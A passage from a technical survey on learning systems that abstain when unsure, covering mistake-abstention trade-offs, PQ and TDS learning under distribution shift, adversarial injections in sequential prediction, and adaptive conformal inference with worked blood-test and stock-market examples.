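Allowing one mistake can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. With 1,000 possible rules and no mistakes allowed, the system abstains at most 999 times. Sayedi and colleagues let the system answer with the majority whenever fewer than $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$ rules disagree with it. Each abstention then eliminates at least 32 rules, so there can be at most 31 abstentions before the first mistake. A mistake leaves at most 31 rules, and the enumeration algorithm finishes with at most 30 more abstentions. Adjusting the threshold as rules are eliminated reduces the maximum total from about 60 to about 45.

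Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle in which someone with two identical eggs must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. The person can skip floors with the first egg, but after it breaks, must go up one floor at a time with the second.

Zhang and Chaudhuri found the exact trade-off for $n$ cut-offs. If the system may make at most $k$ mistakes, the worst-case total of mistakes and abstentions is the largest $t$ for which

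$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{t}{i}\le n ,$$

and no other class of $n$ rules requires more. For 1,000 cut-offs this gives:

| Mistakes permitted | Worst-case total of mistakes and abstentions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 9 | 9 |

The limit on mistakes applies to the whole run, so it is far stricter than an error rate of 5%. It doesn't limit how much harm the one permitted mistake can do.

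These methods have to count or analyse all the surviving rules, which is impossible for large classes, so Sayedi and colleagues give faster methods for particular cases. Suppose an alarm should sound if a machine has any of certain dangerous faults, and nobody knows which of $n$ possible faults are dangerous. If the faults already settled don't decide the answer, the system sounds the alarm when at least two unsettled faults are present and abstains when there is only one. A false alarm shows that at least two faults are harmless, and an abstention settles one, so a system that makes $M$ mistakes abstains at most $n-2M$ times. If no mistakes are allowed, the number of abstentions can grow exponentially with $n$.

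### Without an adversary, and after a shift

If patients arrive in random order, the blood test needs very few abstentions. The system abstains on the next patient only when the reading falls between the highest earlier reading that needed no treatment and the lowest that did. Among all $n+1$ readings, at most two are next to the true cut-off, one on each side, and under exchangeability the new patient is equally likely to have any of them. If no two readings are equal,

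$$P(\text{abstains})\le\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

With 99 earlier patients, the system makes no errors and abstains at most 2% of the time. Researchers call the task of avoiding all errors by abstaining when necessary perfect selective classification. Balcan and colleagues credit El-Yaniv and Wiener with working out the best possible learners for it under a fixed distribution.

Balcan and colleagues then ask how often such a learner can still answer when the inputs come from a new distribution $Q$ instead of the training distribution $P$. Its answers remain correct after any shift as long as the true rule is in the class and doesn't change, so only the answer rate is at risk. Let $B_P(r)$ contain the rules that differ from the truth on at most a share $r$ of the old inputs. The relevant quantity is

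$$\Theta=\sup_{r>\varepsilon}\frac{Q(\text{some rules in } B_P(r) \text{ disagree})}{r}.$$

With enough training examples, the expected answer rate under $Q$ is at least $1-\Theta\varepsilon-\delta$. The required number is proportional to $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension.

Suppose the old readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the true cut-off is 50. The rules that differ from the truth on at most 1% of patients have cut-offs between 49 and 51. They disagree on 2% of patients, so $\Theta$ is 2. If a new clinic sees only borderline patients, with readings spread evenly from 45 to 55, the same rules disagree on 20% of them and $\Theta$ is 20. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guaranteed answer rate falls from $0.98-\delta$ to $0.80-\delta$. If all the new readings are above 100, every rule in the class agrees and the system answers every time. The old and new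 readings then don't overlap, so a guarantee based on the total-variation distance between them would be useless.

### Unanimous and wrong

Above 100, the system's certainty comes entirely from the assumption of a single cut-off. If extremely high readings came from spoiled samples, every rule in the class would still recommend treatment.

The bar example shows how hard such an error can be to discover. Suppose Ben has no calming effect, so a fight breaks out whenever Ann is present. The first and third evenings then end as in the table. On the second evening both surviving pairs still predict peace, but there is a fight. A KWIK learner is only sure to receive the correct answer after abstaining, so it may never learn of the fight. After the third evening only Ann/Ben is left. The system never abstains again, and it predicts peace whenever Ann and Ben are both there. If it gets feedback only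 when it abstains, everything it has observed fits the Ann/Ben rule.

If the system is also told the correct answer after each prediction, the fight on the second evening eliminates both remaining pairs. The version space is then empty, which proves that at least one assumption is wrong. The algorithm of Li, Littman and Walsh checks for this, but here the check finds the problem only after the system has made an error. Their definition requires the limit on abstentions to hold even when the true rule is outside the class, although the answers may then be wrong.

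Noise and concept shift cause similar trouble, because the system never restores a rule it has eliminated. If each label independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the labels from 100 abstentions have a 63% chance of including at least one error, and one error is enough to eliminate the true rule.

The owner could add the three rules in which nobody keeps the peace. The system would then abstain on the second evening, as it should. But larger classes require more abstentions, and Zhang and Chaudhuri show how quickly the number can grow. They let the true rule differ from some rule in the class on up to $l$ inputs. Even if the class contains just one rule, a system allowed fewer than $l$ mistakes may have to abstain without limit, because any input not yet seen might be an exception. If it may make $k\ge l$ mistakes and the class is finite, the total of mistakes and abstentions is at most

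$$e(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1-l)}.$$

For 1,000 rules, one possible exception and three permitted mistakes, the bound is 108, compared with 12 when there are no exceptions.

Another option is to weaken the guarantee. Balcan and colleagues consider a learner that keeps every rule with a training error of at most $\nu$ and answers when all of those rules agree. If the best rule in the class meets that limit, the learner's answers match that rule's, including where it is wrong. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allow the class to be only approximately right. They show that an efficient learner in this setting still leads to efficient reinforcement learning, but that learning can be substantially slower than in the original framework, even for simple problems.

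Balcan and colleagues leave open how to compute the inputs on which all neural networks that fit the training examples give the same answer. Even if this could be computed, the system might abstain nearly all the time, because a class of rules flexible enough to contain the true rule for lung scans probably also contains many that fit the same examples but give different answers on new ones.

Taylor, whose research agenda had set out the problem for AI safety, regards realizability as one of the main weaknesses of KWIK learning. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk from 2016, she proposes a Bayesian variant. The system starts with a prior $Q$ over rules that may be wrong, while the true rule comes from an unknown distribution $P$. The two must satisfy

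$$Q(f)\ge\frac{P(f)}{k}\quad\text{for every rule } f,$$

which she calls a "grain of truth" assumption. Any error is then at most $k$ times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$. If $k=100$, a system that keeps the chance of a disaster below 0.01% by its own prior keeps the true chance below 1%. This permits a badly mistaken prior, but it still excludes any true rule to which the prior gives no probability. Taylor reports only initial results, which suggest that a system can perform well and avoid catastrophes in at least some settings, such as supervised learning with inputs that arrive one at a time.

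## Can abstention be confined to unfamiliar inputs?

An adversary can force the unanimity rule to abstain without limit by sending blood readings that always fall where the surviving cut-offs disagree. Abstaining is the right response to readings chosen to trip the system up, and is mainly a problem when the patients are ordinary. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts errors on every input but abstentions only on inputs from the familiar distribution $P$. This change makes guarantees possible for every class of finite VC dimension, however the new inputs arise.

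A limit on familiar abstentions also says something about the distribution in use, $Q$:

$$Q(\text{abstains})\le P(\text{abstains})+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

If the two distributions don't overlap, the system may have to abstain on everything, so the bound rightly gives no useful limit. If some inputs become at most five times as common, abstentions on them also become at most five times as common.

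A scoring rule that does not penalize abstentions on unfamiliar inputs can hide harm. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and is highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because its developers trained it on light-skinned ones. Under this rule, a system that abstained on every dark-skinned face could have a perfect score. The researchers advise against using their method in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse training data, even if that costs more.

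### Looking at the new inputs first

Suppose an illness shows up as a blood reading within some narrow band, and nobody knows where the band is. The system has readings from 1,000 patients, all healthy. The band could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between or beyond these readings, so the unanimity rule would abstain on every new reading. A system that always answers "healthy" could be wrong about every new patient, since all their readings might fall in the band.

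The system can do better if it sees a batch of new readings before it answers. It can abstain in any gap that contains more than 20 of 1,000 new readings and answer "healthy" everywhere else. It then makes at most 20 errors, because the whole band lies in one gap. If the new patients come from the same source as the old ones, the chance that any gap contains more than 20 of them is below one in 2,000. An adversary can put more than 20 readings in at most 47 gaps, so most ordinary patients still get an answer.

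When many readings fall in a gap, each looks normal by itself and only their number is suspicious. A system that decides where to abstain before seeing the new inputs cannot take that number into account. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary who finds a single input such a system gets wrong can submit it repeatedly.

Their framework is called PQ learning, after the two distributions. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. One fixed rule $f$ from a known class gives the correct answers under both. The learner outputs a rule $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it will answer, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ these must satisfy

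$$P(x\notin S)+Q\big(x\in S \text{ and } h(x)\ne f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon .$$

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. It trains $h$ on the labelled examples in the ordinary way. Since the true rule is in the class, $h$ can fit all of them.
2. It looks for a rival rule in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the new inputs not yet rejected.
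3. If the disagreements make up more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, the system will abstain wherever the rival and $h$ differ. The algorithm then returns to step 2.
4. If no rival reaches that share, the algorithm stops, and the system answers with $h$ on everything that remains.

Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. When the algorithm stops, $h$ is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch. The true rule is a possible rival, so if $h$ made more errors than that on the remaining inputs, the true rule would qualify at step 2 and the algorithm would continue.

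False abstentions are rare because Rejectron never rejects a training input. A few rules from a class of finite VC dimension define the rejected region, and a region that simple is unlikely to contain much of $P$ without containing any of the $n$ training examples drawn from $P$.

Developers can find the rivals with ordinary training software. They label the training examples with $h$ and repeat each one $n+1$ times, then add each remaining new input once with the opposite of the label $h$ assigns. The best rival is the rule with the fewest errors on this artificial data.

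With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result satisfies

$$Q(\text{answers and is wrong})\le 2\varepsilon^*,\qquad P(\text{abstains})\le\varepsilon^*,\qquad \varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. For $d=10$, $\delta=0.01$ and a million examples of each kind, this allows up to 6.8% errors and 3.4% false abstentions. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the limits are 57% and 29%, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

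The error limit is a share of all new cases, including rejected ones, so a system that rejects most cases can meet it even if many of its answers are wrong.

A version of the guarantee also holds for a single batch that an adversary has tampered with. The adversary knows $h$, the training data and the algorithm, and may replace any number of ordinary inputs with others. The system makes few errors in the batch, and it abstains on few inputs that the adversary left alone. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a simple variant of the algorithm on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. It was highly accurate on the letters it answered, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

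Fang and colleagues later showed that familiar examples alone are often not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. PQ learning avoids this difficulty partly because it can use the unlabelled new inputs, and partly because its task is easier. It only has to reject enough of the unfamiliar inputs on which $h$ might be wrong, rather than every unfamiliar input.

PQ learning can be slower than learning without a shift, where errors fall roughly in proportion to $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no PQ learner can bring the sum of errors and false abstentions below the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving that sum takes four times as many examples.

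### A fixed price for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade, whose learner minimises its worst-case loss on the new batch, get the faster rate back. If every abstention costs $c$ and an error costs 1, the learner's expected loss is at most

$$c\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

Suppose 10% of new cases are of a kind absent from training, the rest are distributed as before, and an abstention counts a tenth as much as an error. With $d=10$ and a million examples of each kind, the bound is 0.01 plus about 0.0004. A learner told exactly which cases were unfamiliar could abstain on those and get essentially the same guarantee.

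This is possible because the worst-case loss depends only on the rules that fit the training data and on the unlabelled batch, and the learner has both. PQ learning is harder in this respect because it must separately limit abstentions on future inputs from $P$, even if none arrive.

The fixed penalty for abstaining suits a hospital that knows what a second opinion costs. It protects ordinary patients less, because the bound limits the total loss but not how that loss is distributed among patients. When the distributions don't overlap, the bound is at least $c$, which is no better than the loss from always abstaining.

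### Rejecting the whole batch

Rejectron needs few examples by the standards of learning theory, but it may need a lot of computing time. It assumes that developers can always find the rule with the fewest errors on a given dataset, and no efficient way to do this is known for many simple classes of rules.

In 2024 Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed a coarser task, testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. The learner sees labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs, then either accepts or rejects the new inputs as a whole. If it accepts, it must supply a rule whose error rate under $Q$ is at most $\varepsilon$. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, it must accept. The learner must meet both requirements with high probability. Because it can only reject the inputs as a whole, a hospital that moved a tenth of its patients to a new scanner might lose the system's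 help with all its patients.

In return, the learner can be fast when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan found efficient algorithms for several classes in this setting, with no assumption about the new inputs. This gave reason to hope that rejecting inputs in bulk would be easier than judging them one by one, even without such a distribution.

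Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that, with no assumption about the training distribution, any efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. The reverse is easy, because we can run a PQ learner and reject the whole batch if the learner abstains on more than a small share of the inputs.

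A PQ learner can be built from a TDS learner by first running the TDS learner on the old and new inputs. If it accepts, the PQ learner uses its rule to answer every input. If it rejects, it has distinguished a batch of new inputs from a batch of old ones, and this can be turned into a test for single inputs. Suppose the TDS learner accepts batches of 100 old inputs 99% of the time and batches of 100 new inputs 49% of the time. If we replace the old inputs with new ones one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 50 points over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by half a point or more. With the other 99 places filled as they were at that step, whether the learner accepts is weak evidence of whether the input in the remaining place is old or new.

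One such hint is nearly worthless, but the algorithm combines many. It uses the hints to sort inputs into regions and runs the TDS learner again within each region, until every region is of one of these types:

| Type of region | What the system does there |
|---|---|
| The TDS learner accepts | Answers with the rule it supplies |
| Contains almost none of the old inputs | Abstains |
| Contains almost none of the new inputs | Answers anything, since few errors can result |

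The usual ways of combining weak tests would fail here because they reweight the inputs, and a rule that does well on the reweighted inputs may do badly on the real ones. Sorting inputs into regions avoids this problem because the errors in the separate regions add up.

The equivalence makes fast algorithms unlikely for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold. Klivans and colleagues show that TDS learning of halfspaces with error $\varepsilon$ is at least as hard as ordinary learning of rules that accept an input only when about $1/\varepsilon$ halfspaces all accept it. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that task, even with two halfspaces. This is strong evidence, though not a proof, that no efficient method exists. The result concerns computing time, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee for Rejectron.

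Developers can avoid the difficulty by making assumptions about the training distribution. Klivans and colleagues also found an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces that, before it sees the new batch, may construct any input and ask for the correct answer. It estimates the direction of the boundary and answers only for inputs far enough from the boundary, then rescales the remaining training inputs and repeats. With high probability, every answer it gives is right, as Rivest and Sloan required of a reliable learner. But the constructed inputs may be unrealistic, and a doctor may be unable to choose the right referral for a scan that no patient could have.

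### A contaminated stream

All these methods start with a clean training set and receive the new inputs in batches. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removes both advantages. Inputs arrive one at a time for $T$ rounds. In each round, an adversary either allows an input to be drawn from a fixed "clean" distribution or injects one of its own. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct answer, but it is never told which inputs were injected. Errors count in every round and abstentions only in clean ones, so the learner cannot calculate its own score.

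*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) uses computer processors as an example. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or it can wait until the condition resolves. Either way, it learns the right answer. A wrong guess wastes work, but waiting on an ordinary program loses the speed gained by guessing.

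Goel and colleagues showed that a learner that knows the clean distribution can keep mistakes to the order of $d^2\log T$ and expected false abstentions to the order of $d$, even if the adversary injects most of the inputs. For an unknown distribution, they had algorithms only for special classes, with errors and false abstentions totaling about $\sqrt T$.

Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that this gap exists even for a class of VC dimension 1. Their inputs are the nodes of a tree, and the true label is "yes" only for nodes on one hidden path from the root. Suppose there are a million rounds, split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and each node has 1,000 children. In each block, the inputs are random children of the node that the path has reached, and only one of that node's children is on the path.

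Until that child appears, any child the learner hasn't seen before has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one. Answering "no" carries at least that risk of error, and answering "yes" is usually far riskier. The adversary has chosen one block at random to be clean and injected all the others, but every block looks the same, so each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as false. Either choice therefore adds about a thousandth of an expected mistake or false abstention per round on a large share of the rounds. Because what the learner discovers in one block does not help it in the next, the total is on the order of 1,000, or $\sqrt T$.

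### When to guess and when to abstain

Blanchard and colleagues improved the algorithms by measuring how much remains unsettled among the surviving rules $V$. A set of rules "shatters" some inputs if it can label them in every possible way. Let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that $V$ shatters $k$ fresh inputs from the clean distribution. For $k=1$, this is simply the chance that the surviving rules disagree on an ordinary input. The weighted shattering potential combines all these probabilities:

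$$\Theta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V).$$

Here $\beta$ is a number that the developers choose, and $\rho_0(V)$ is 1 as long as any rule survives. For a new input, the learner divides the surviving rules into those that answer "yes" and those that answer "no", and computes the potential of each group. If both potentials exceed three quarters of the current potential, it abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer of the group with the larger potential. If that answer turns out to be wrong, it eliminates the rules in that group.

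In the blood-test example, suppose ordinary readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the surviving cut-offs lie between 40 and 60, and $\beta$ is one million. The rules disagree on the 20% of ordinary readings that fall in this gap, so the potential is $1+0.2\beta=200{,}001$. Learning the correct label for a reading of 50 would reduce the potential to 100,001, whichever label it was. The unanimity rule would abstain here, but this learner guesses, because a wrong guess would at least halve the gap. It starts to abstain only when fewer than one in a million ordinary readings fall in the gap. After that, an adversary can send readings from the gap forever without causing an error, and the learner will hardly ever abstain on ordinary patients.

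The proof for any class of VC dimension $d$ is short. A mistake leaves the group with the smaller potential, which is at most three quarters of the total. The potential starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, because the true rule survives. Therefore

$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

When the learner abstains, the two groups' potentials add up to more than one and a half times the total potential. The excess can come only from shattered sets that include the new input. Averaged over clean inputs, such sets contribute at most $1/\beta$ of the total potential, so their contribution exceeds half of it with probability at most $2/\beta$. Over $T$ rounds, the learner therefore makes at most $2T/\beta$ false abstentions in expectation.

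With $T=1{,}000{,}000$, $d=10$ and $\beta=T$, the learner makes at most about 480 mistakes and has at most two expected false abstentions, whatever the adversary does. However, it achieves this by guessing before it has learned enough to answer reliably, and it may make all 480 mistakes early on.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

The learner usually doesn't know the clean distribution and cannot safely estimate it from a contaminated history. An adversary can inject many copies of one input to make the unsettled part of the history look arbitrarily small.

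*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first general guarantee. Its algorithm combines many simple learners, each based on a different guess about which past inputs were clean. For every class of finite VC dimension $d$, it limits mistakes over $T$ rounds to the order of $T^{3\alpha}$ and false abstentions to roughly $d^2T^{1-\alpha}$, for any chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3. With $\alpha=1/4$ and $d=10$, a million rounds could include about 32,000 mistakes, and the limit on false abstentions would be above a million, which would allow one in every round.

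Blanchard and colleagues instead count unsettled sets in the history itself. A set of past examples is unsettled if, with all other labels held fixed, every possible labelling of that set fits some rule in the class. In the blood test, if the highest reading that needed no treatment was 40 and the lowest that did was 60, only those two examples are unsettled. The new potential sums $\beta^k$ over all unsettled sets, where $k$ is the number of examples in the set and $\beta$ is now small. The rule for abstaining stays the same. Extra copies of an example add nothing to this sum. Giving older examples more weight removes a logarithmic factor from the bound.

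Each new example can raise the potential by a factor of at most $1+\beta$, and each mistake lowers it by at least a quarter, so the number of mistakes is at most of the order of $\beta T$. The bound on false abstentions again uses the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. Any history contains at most about $2d/\beta$ examples on which the learner would have abstained if that example had come last. Because the clean inputs are exchangeable, the latest of $i$ clean inputs is one of these examples with probability at most about $2d/(\beta i)$.

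Choosing $\beta=T^{\alpha-1}$ gives mistakes of the order of $T^{\alpha}$ and false abstentions of the order of $dT^{1-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1. For a million rounds and $d=10$, these are the orders of magnitude before constant factors:

| $\alpha$ | Mistakes | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32 | 316,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3/4 | 32,000 | 320 |

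For the version without extra weight on older examples, the explicit bounds at $\alpha=1/2$ are about 3,500 mistakes and 98,000 false abstentions, compared with 480 and two when the learner knows what ordinary inputs look like.

By running up to $d$ copies of the tree at once, Blanchard and colleagues also prove that for some classes no learner can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. But the constants leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. In our example, the lower bound guarantees only about one mistake for a learner limited to 10,000 false abstentions.

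A modified algorithm achieves nearly the same bounds with less feedback, when the learner sees the correct answer only after giving its own. This is the reverse of "knows what it knows" learning, which guarantees the learner the correct answer only after it abstains. The modified algorithm suits a system whose answers are checked but whose abstentions are not followed up.

### An adversary who reacts

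The bounds for an unknown clean distribution assume that the adversary fixes all its injections in advance, but a spammer who watches which messages get through will adapt later ones. The ranking argument fails against such an adversary, because it would have injected different inputs if the clean inputs had arrived in a different order. When the clean distribution is known, the bound of 480 mistakes and two false abstentions holds even against an adversary who adapts.

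When the distribution is unknown, Yu and Blanchard, and later Blanchard and colleagues, prove guarantees against such an adversary only for classes that also have finite "reduction dimension". This means that fixing the labels of a few examples can restrict the class's behaviour on any given set of inputs in only a limited number of ways. Halfspaces have this property. For halfspaces with $p$ measurements, Blanchard and colleagues guarantee mistakes of order $T^\alpha+p^5\log^5T$ and false abstentions of order $p^5T^{1-\alpha}\log^5T$.

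The growth with $T$ is nearly the best possible, but the other factors are very large. With two measurements and a million rounds, $p^5\log^5T$ is about 16 million, which exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing at this scale. For this special case, Edelman and Goel have a different algorithm whose errors and false abstentions total about $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. It is still unknown whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against an adversary who reacts. It is also unknown whether efficient algorithms exist, since computing the potential typically takes time exponential in $d$.

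### The rule that must not change

These results allow almost any change in the inputs, but their main guarantees require one fixed, noise-free rule from a class of finite VC dimension. Even injected inputs come with correct labels. If an adversary could falsify a single label, the learner might permanently eliminate the true rule.

Goldwasser and colleagues studied a weaker assumption, that some rule in the class has an error rate of at most $\eta$ on both the old and the new cases. They proved that no learner can then guarantee a combined rate of errors and false abstentions below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, this limit is 10% multiplied by a constant.

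Finite VC dimension is a mild condition in theory, but every bound depends on the dimension $d$. For a class with $d$ equal to one million, which is modest for a neural network, Rejectron would need about 20 billion labelled examples to guarantee at most 20% errors and 10% false abstentions.

None of these methods protects against concept shift. Goldwasser and colleagues chose the detection of illegal images as one of their examples because US law defines such images by their content alone, so the right answer for an image stays the same until the law changes. If the law changed, the rules that fit the old labels would still agree on familiar kinds of images, and the system would give the old answer without abstaining.

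## Can error rates be controlled on any sequence of events?

A system that learns the correct answer after every prediction can keep its long-run miss rate near any chosen level, no matter how the inputs or the rule linking them to answers change (a change in the rule is called concept shift). This holds even if an adversary chooses each case after studying the system, and the proof makes no assumptions about probability. However, the guarantee covers only the average over the whole sequence, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual one.

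### Adjusting after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, build prediction sets in much the same way as split conformal prediction, but replace the permitted miss rate $\alpha$ with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes after each case. If the set misses the correct answer, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The next level is

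$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Suppose the target miss rate is 10% and the step size $\gamma$ is 0.005, as in their experiments. A miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. The set contains every possible answer if the level falls below 0 and is empty if the level rises above 1.

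The proof that the miss rate approaches $\alpha$ takes three steps.

1. The working level always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. It moves by less than $\gamma$ at a time. Once it is below 0, the next set contains every answer, so the result is a hit and the level rises. Once it is above 1, the next set is empty, so the result is a miss and the level falls.
2. If we add up the first $T$ updates, all the intermediate levels cancel, leaving $\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma\big(\alpha T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t\big)$.
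3. By step 1, the left side is at most $\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma$ in size. Dividing by $\gamma T$ gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

If the working level starts at 0.1, the bound is 0.905/5, or about 0.18, after 1,000 cases and about 0.018 after 10,000. The miss rate over 10,000 cases is therefore between 8.2% and 11.8%.

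Most of this allowance is for missing too rarely, which means the sets are larger than necessary. The level starts only 0.105 above the bottom of its range, so the same proof limits the excess misses to 0.105/0.005, or 21, for a sequence of any length. At most 121 of the first 1,000 sets can miss, and at most 1,021 of the first 10,000.

### Nine full sets and an empty one

A system can satisfy this guarantee without looking at any data. For example, it could give every tenth patient an empty set and everyone else a set of all four referrals. Its miss rate would be 10% on every possible sequence, but its sets would be useless. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of trivial solution to argue that long-run coverage is not enough.

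Adaptive conformal inference can end up behaving almost the same way. Suppose the calibration scores never change, and a new scanner gives every correct referral a higher score than any of them. The sets leave out the correct referral for 23 patients in a row before the working level falls below 0. The method then repeats a cycle of nine sets that contain every referral and one that leaves out the correct one. The developers have to update the calibration scores or the model to get useful sets again.

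A long run of easy cases makes a sudden change more harmful. If the first 1,800 sets all contain the right answer, the working level climbs from 0.1 to 1. The new scanner then causes 223 misses in a row, yet the miss rate over all 2,023 patients is still only 11%.

A larger step shortens such runs. With $\gamma=0.05$, the first run of misses would last for three patients instead of 23, but every chance miss would lower the working level by 0.045, almost half its starting value. Gibbs and Candès analyse this trade-off under a simplified model in which the score function stays fixed and conditions follow a stable random process. Their bound on how far the chance of a miss differs from 10% is smallest when $\gamma$ is proportional to the square root of the average change in the ideal level from one case to the next. Even when this rule gives 0.005 as the best step and the calibration scores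 are ideal, the bound allows a root-mean-square difference of about seven percentage points.

### A test on the stock market

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, which they measured as the square of a stock's daily return. Turbulent days tend to cluster, so, as Stocker and colleagues explain, a threshold calibrated in a calm period is too low during a panic. Gibbs and Candès refitted a standard forecasting model each day on the latest 1,250 trading days, about five years. They defined the score as the forecast error divided by the forecast and calibrated the threshold on the latest 1,250 scores. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the level fixed at 10%.

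Gibbs and Candès measured coverage in moving windows of 500 days. With the adaptive method, coverage stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss, a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. With the fixed level, coverage moved far from 90% on four stocks, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They selected these four from twelve because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

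The theorem guarantees much less than this. In a longer sequence, the working level could fall from the top of its range to the bottom in a single window, so up to 252 of the 500 sets could miss. The good results also depended partly on the choice of score. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing the error by the forecast, coverage varied much more, although the guarantee was the same.

### Guarantees for shorter periods

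Several later methods adjust the score threshold $q_t$ directly, raising it after a miss and lowering it after a hit. This amounts to taking a step downhill on the pinball loss. If the correct answer has score $S_t$, the loss is

$$\ell_t(q)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)(S_t-q) & \text{if } S_t>q,\\ \alpha(q-S_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a 10% target, a threshold that is too low incurs nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. The regret is the method's total loss minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight.

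The trivial solution has high regret. Suppose scores can range from 0 to 100 but the correct answer always scores 50. If the threshold is 100 in nine cases and 0 in the tenth, the loss is 5 in each of the nine and 45 in the tenth, an average of 9 per case. A constant threshold of 50 would have no loss.

The slope of the loss at $q_t$ is $\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t$, so the gap between the long-run miss rate and its target is the size of the average slope. This observation has led to a more general aim called gradient equilibrium, proposed in 2025, which a method reaches if the average slope of its losses approaches zero. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) trace this aim to the study of long-run coverage in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. With squared error as the loss, gradient equilibrium means that forecasts that are too high balance those that are too low, so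 large errors in opposite directions can cancel. Bhatnagar and colleagues also point out that coverage and regret bounds do not generally imply each other.

A method can have low regret over a whole year and still perform badly for a month. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) therefore run several copies of their earlier method with different step sizes, from 0.001 to 0.128 in their experiments, and give more weight to those with the lowest recent losses. For every window of a chosen length, they bound how much the combined method's loss exceeds that of a level that moves with the conditions. The bound is smaller for longer windows and larger when the ideal level moves more. The long-run miss rate can be slightly off target, but they found the difference too small to matter in practice.

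Bhatnagar and colleagues bound the regret for windows of all lengths at once. Their method starts a new copy at every step and gives it a limited lifetime, so some copies learn only from cases after the latest change. If scores lie between 0 and $D$, the regret in any window of $k$ cases out of $T$ is at most

$$15D\sqrt{k(\log T+1)}.$$

With a 10% target, this exceeds the largest possible loss in any window shorter than about 2,400 cases, so the evidence that the method works over shorter periods comes from experiments.

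In one of these experiments, Bhatnagar and colleagues used 4,227 daily time series from a forecasting competition, on subjects such as finance and demographics. They scaled each series to between 0 and 1 and tested the methods on its last 120 days, with the true values arriving 30 at a time. The table gives the results for Prophet, a popular forecasting model that was inaccurate on these data. The last column shows how far the miss rate was from 10% in the worst 20-day window, averaged over the series.

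| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Median interval width | Worst 20-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction on all past scores | 59.9% | 0.349 | 61 points |
| More weight on recent scores | 71.5% | 0.356 | 56 points |
| Several step sizes, adjusting the working level | 76.7% | 0.344 | 40 points |
| Several step sizes, adjusting the interval width | 86.6% | 0.352 | 21 points |
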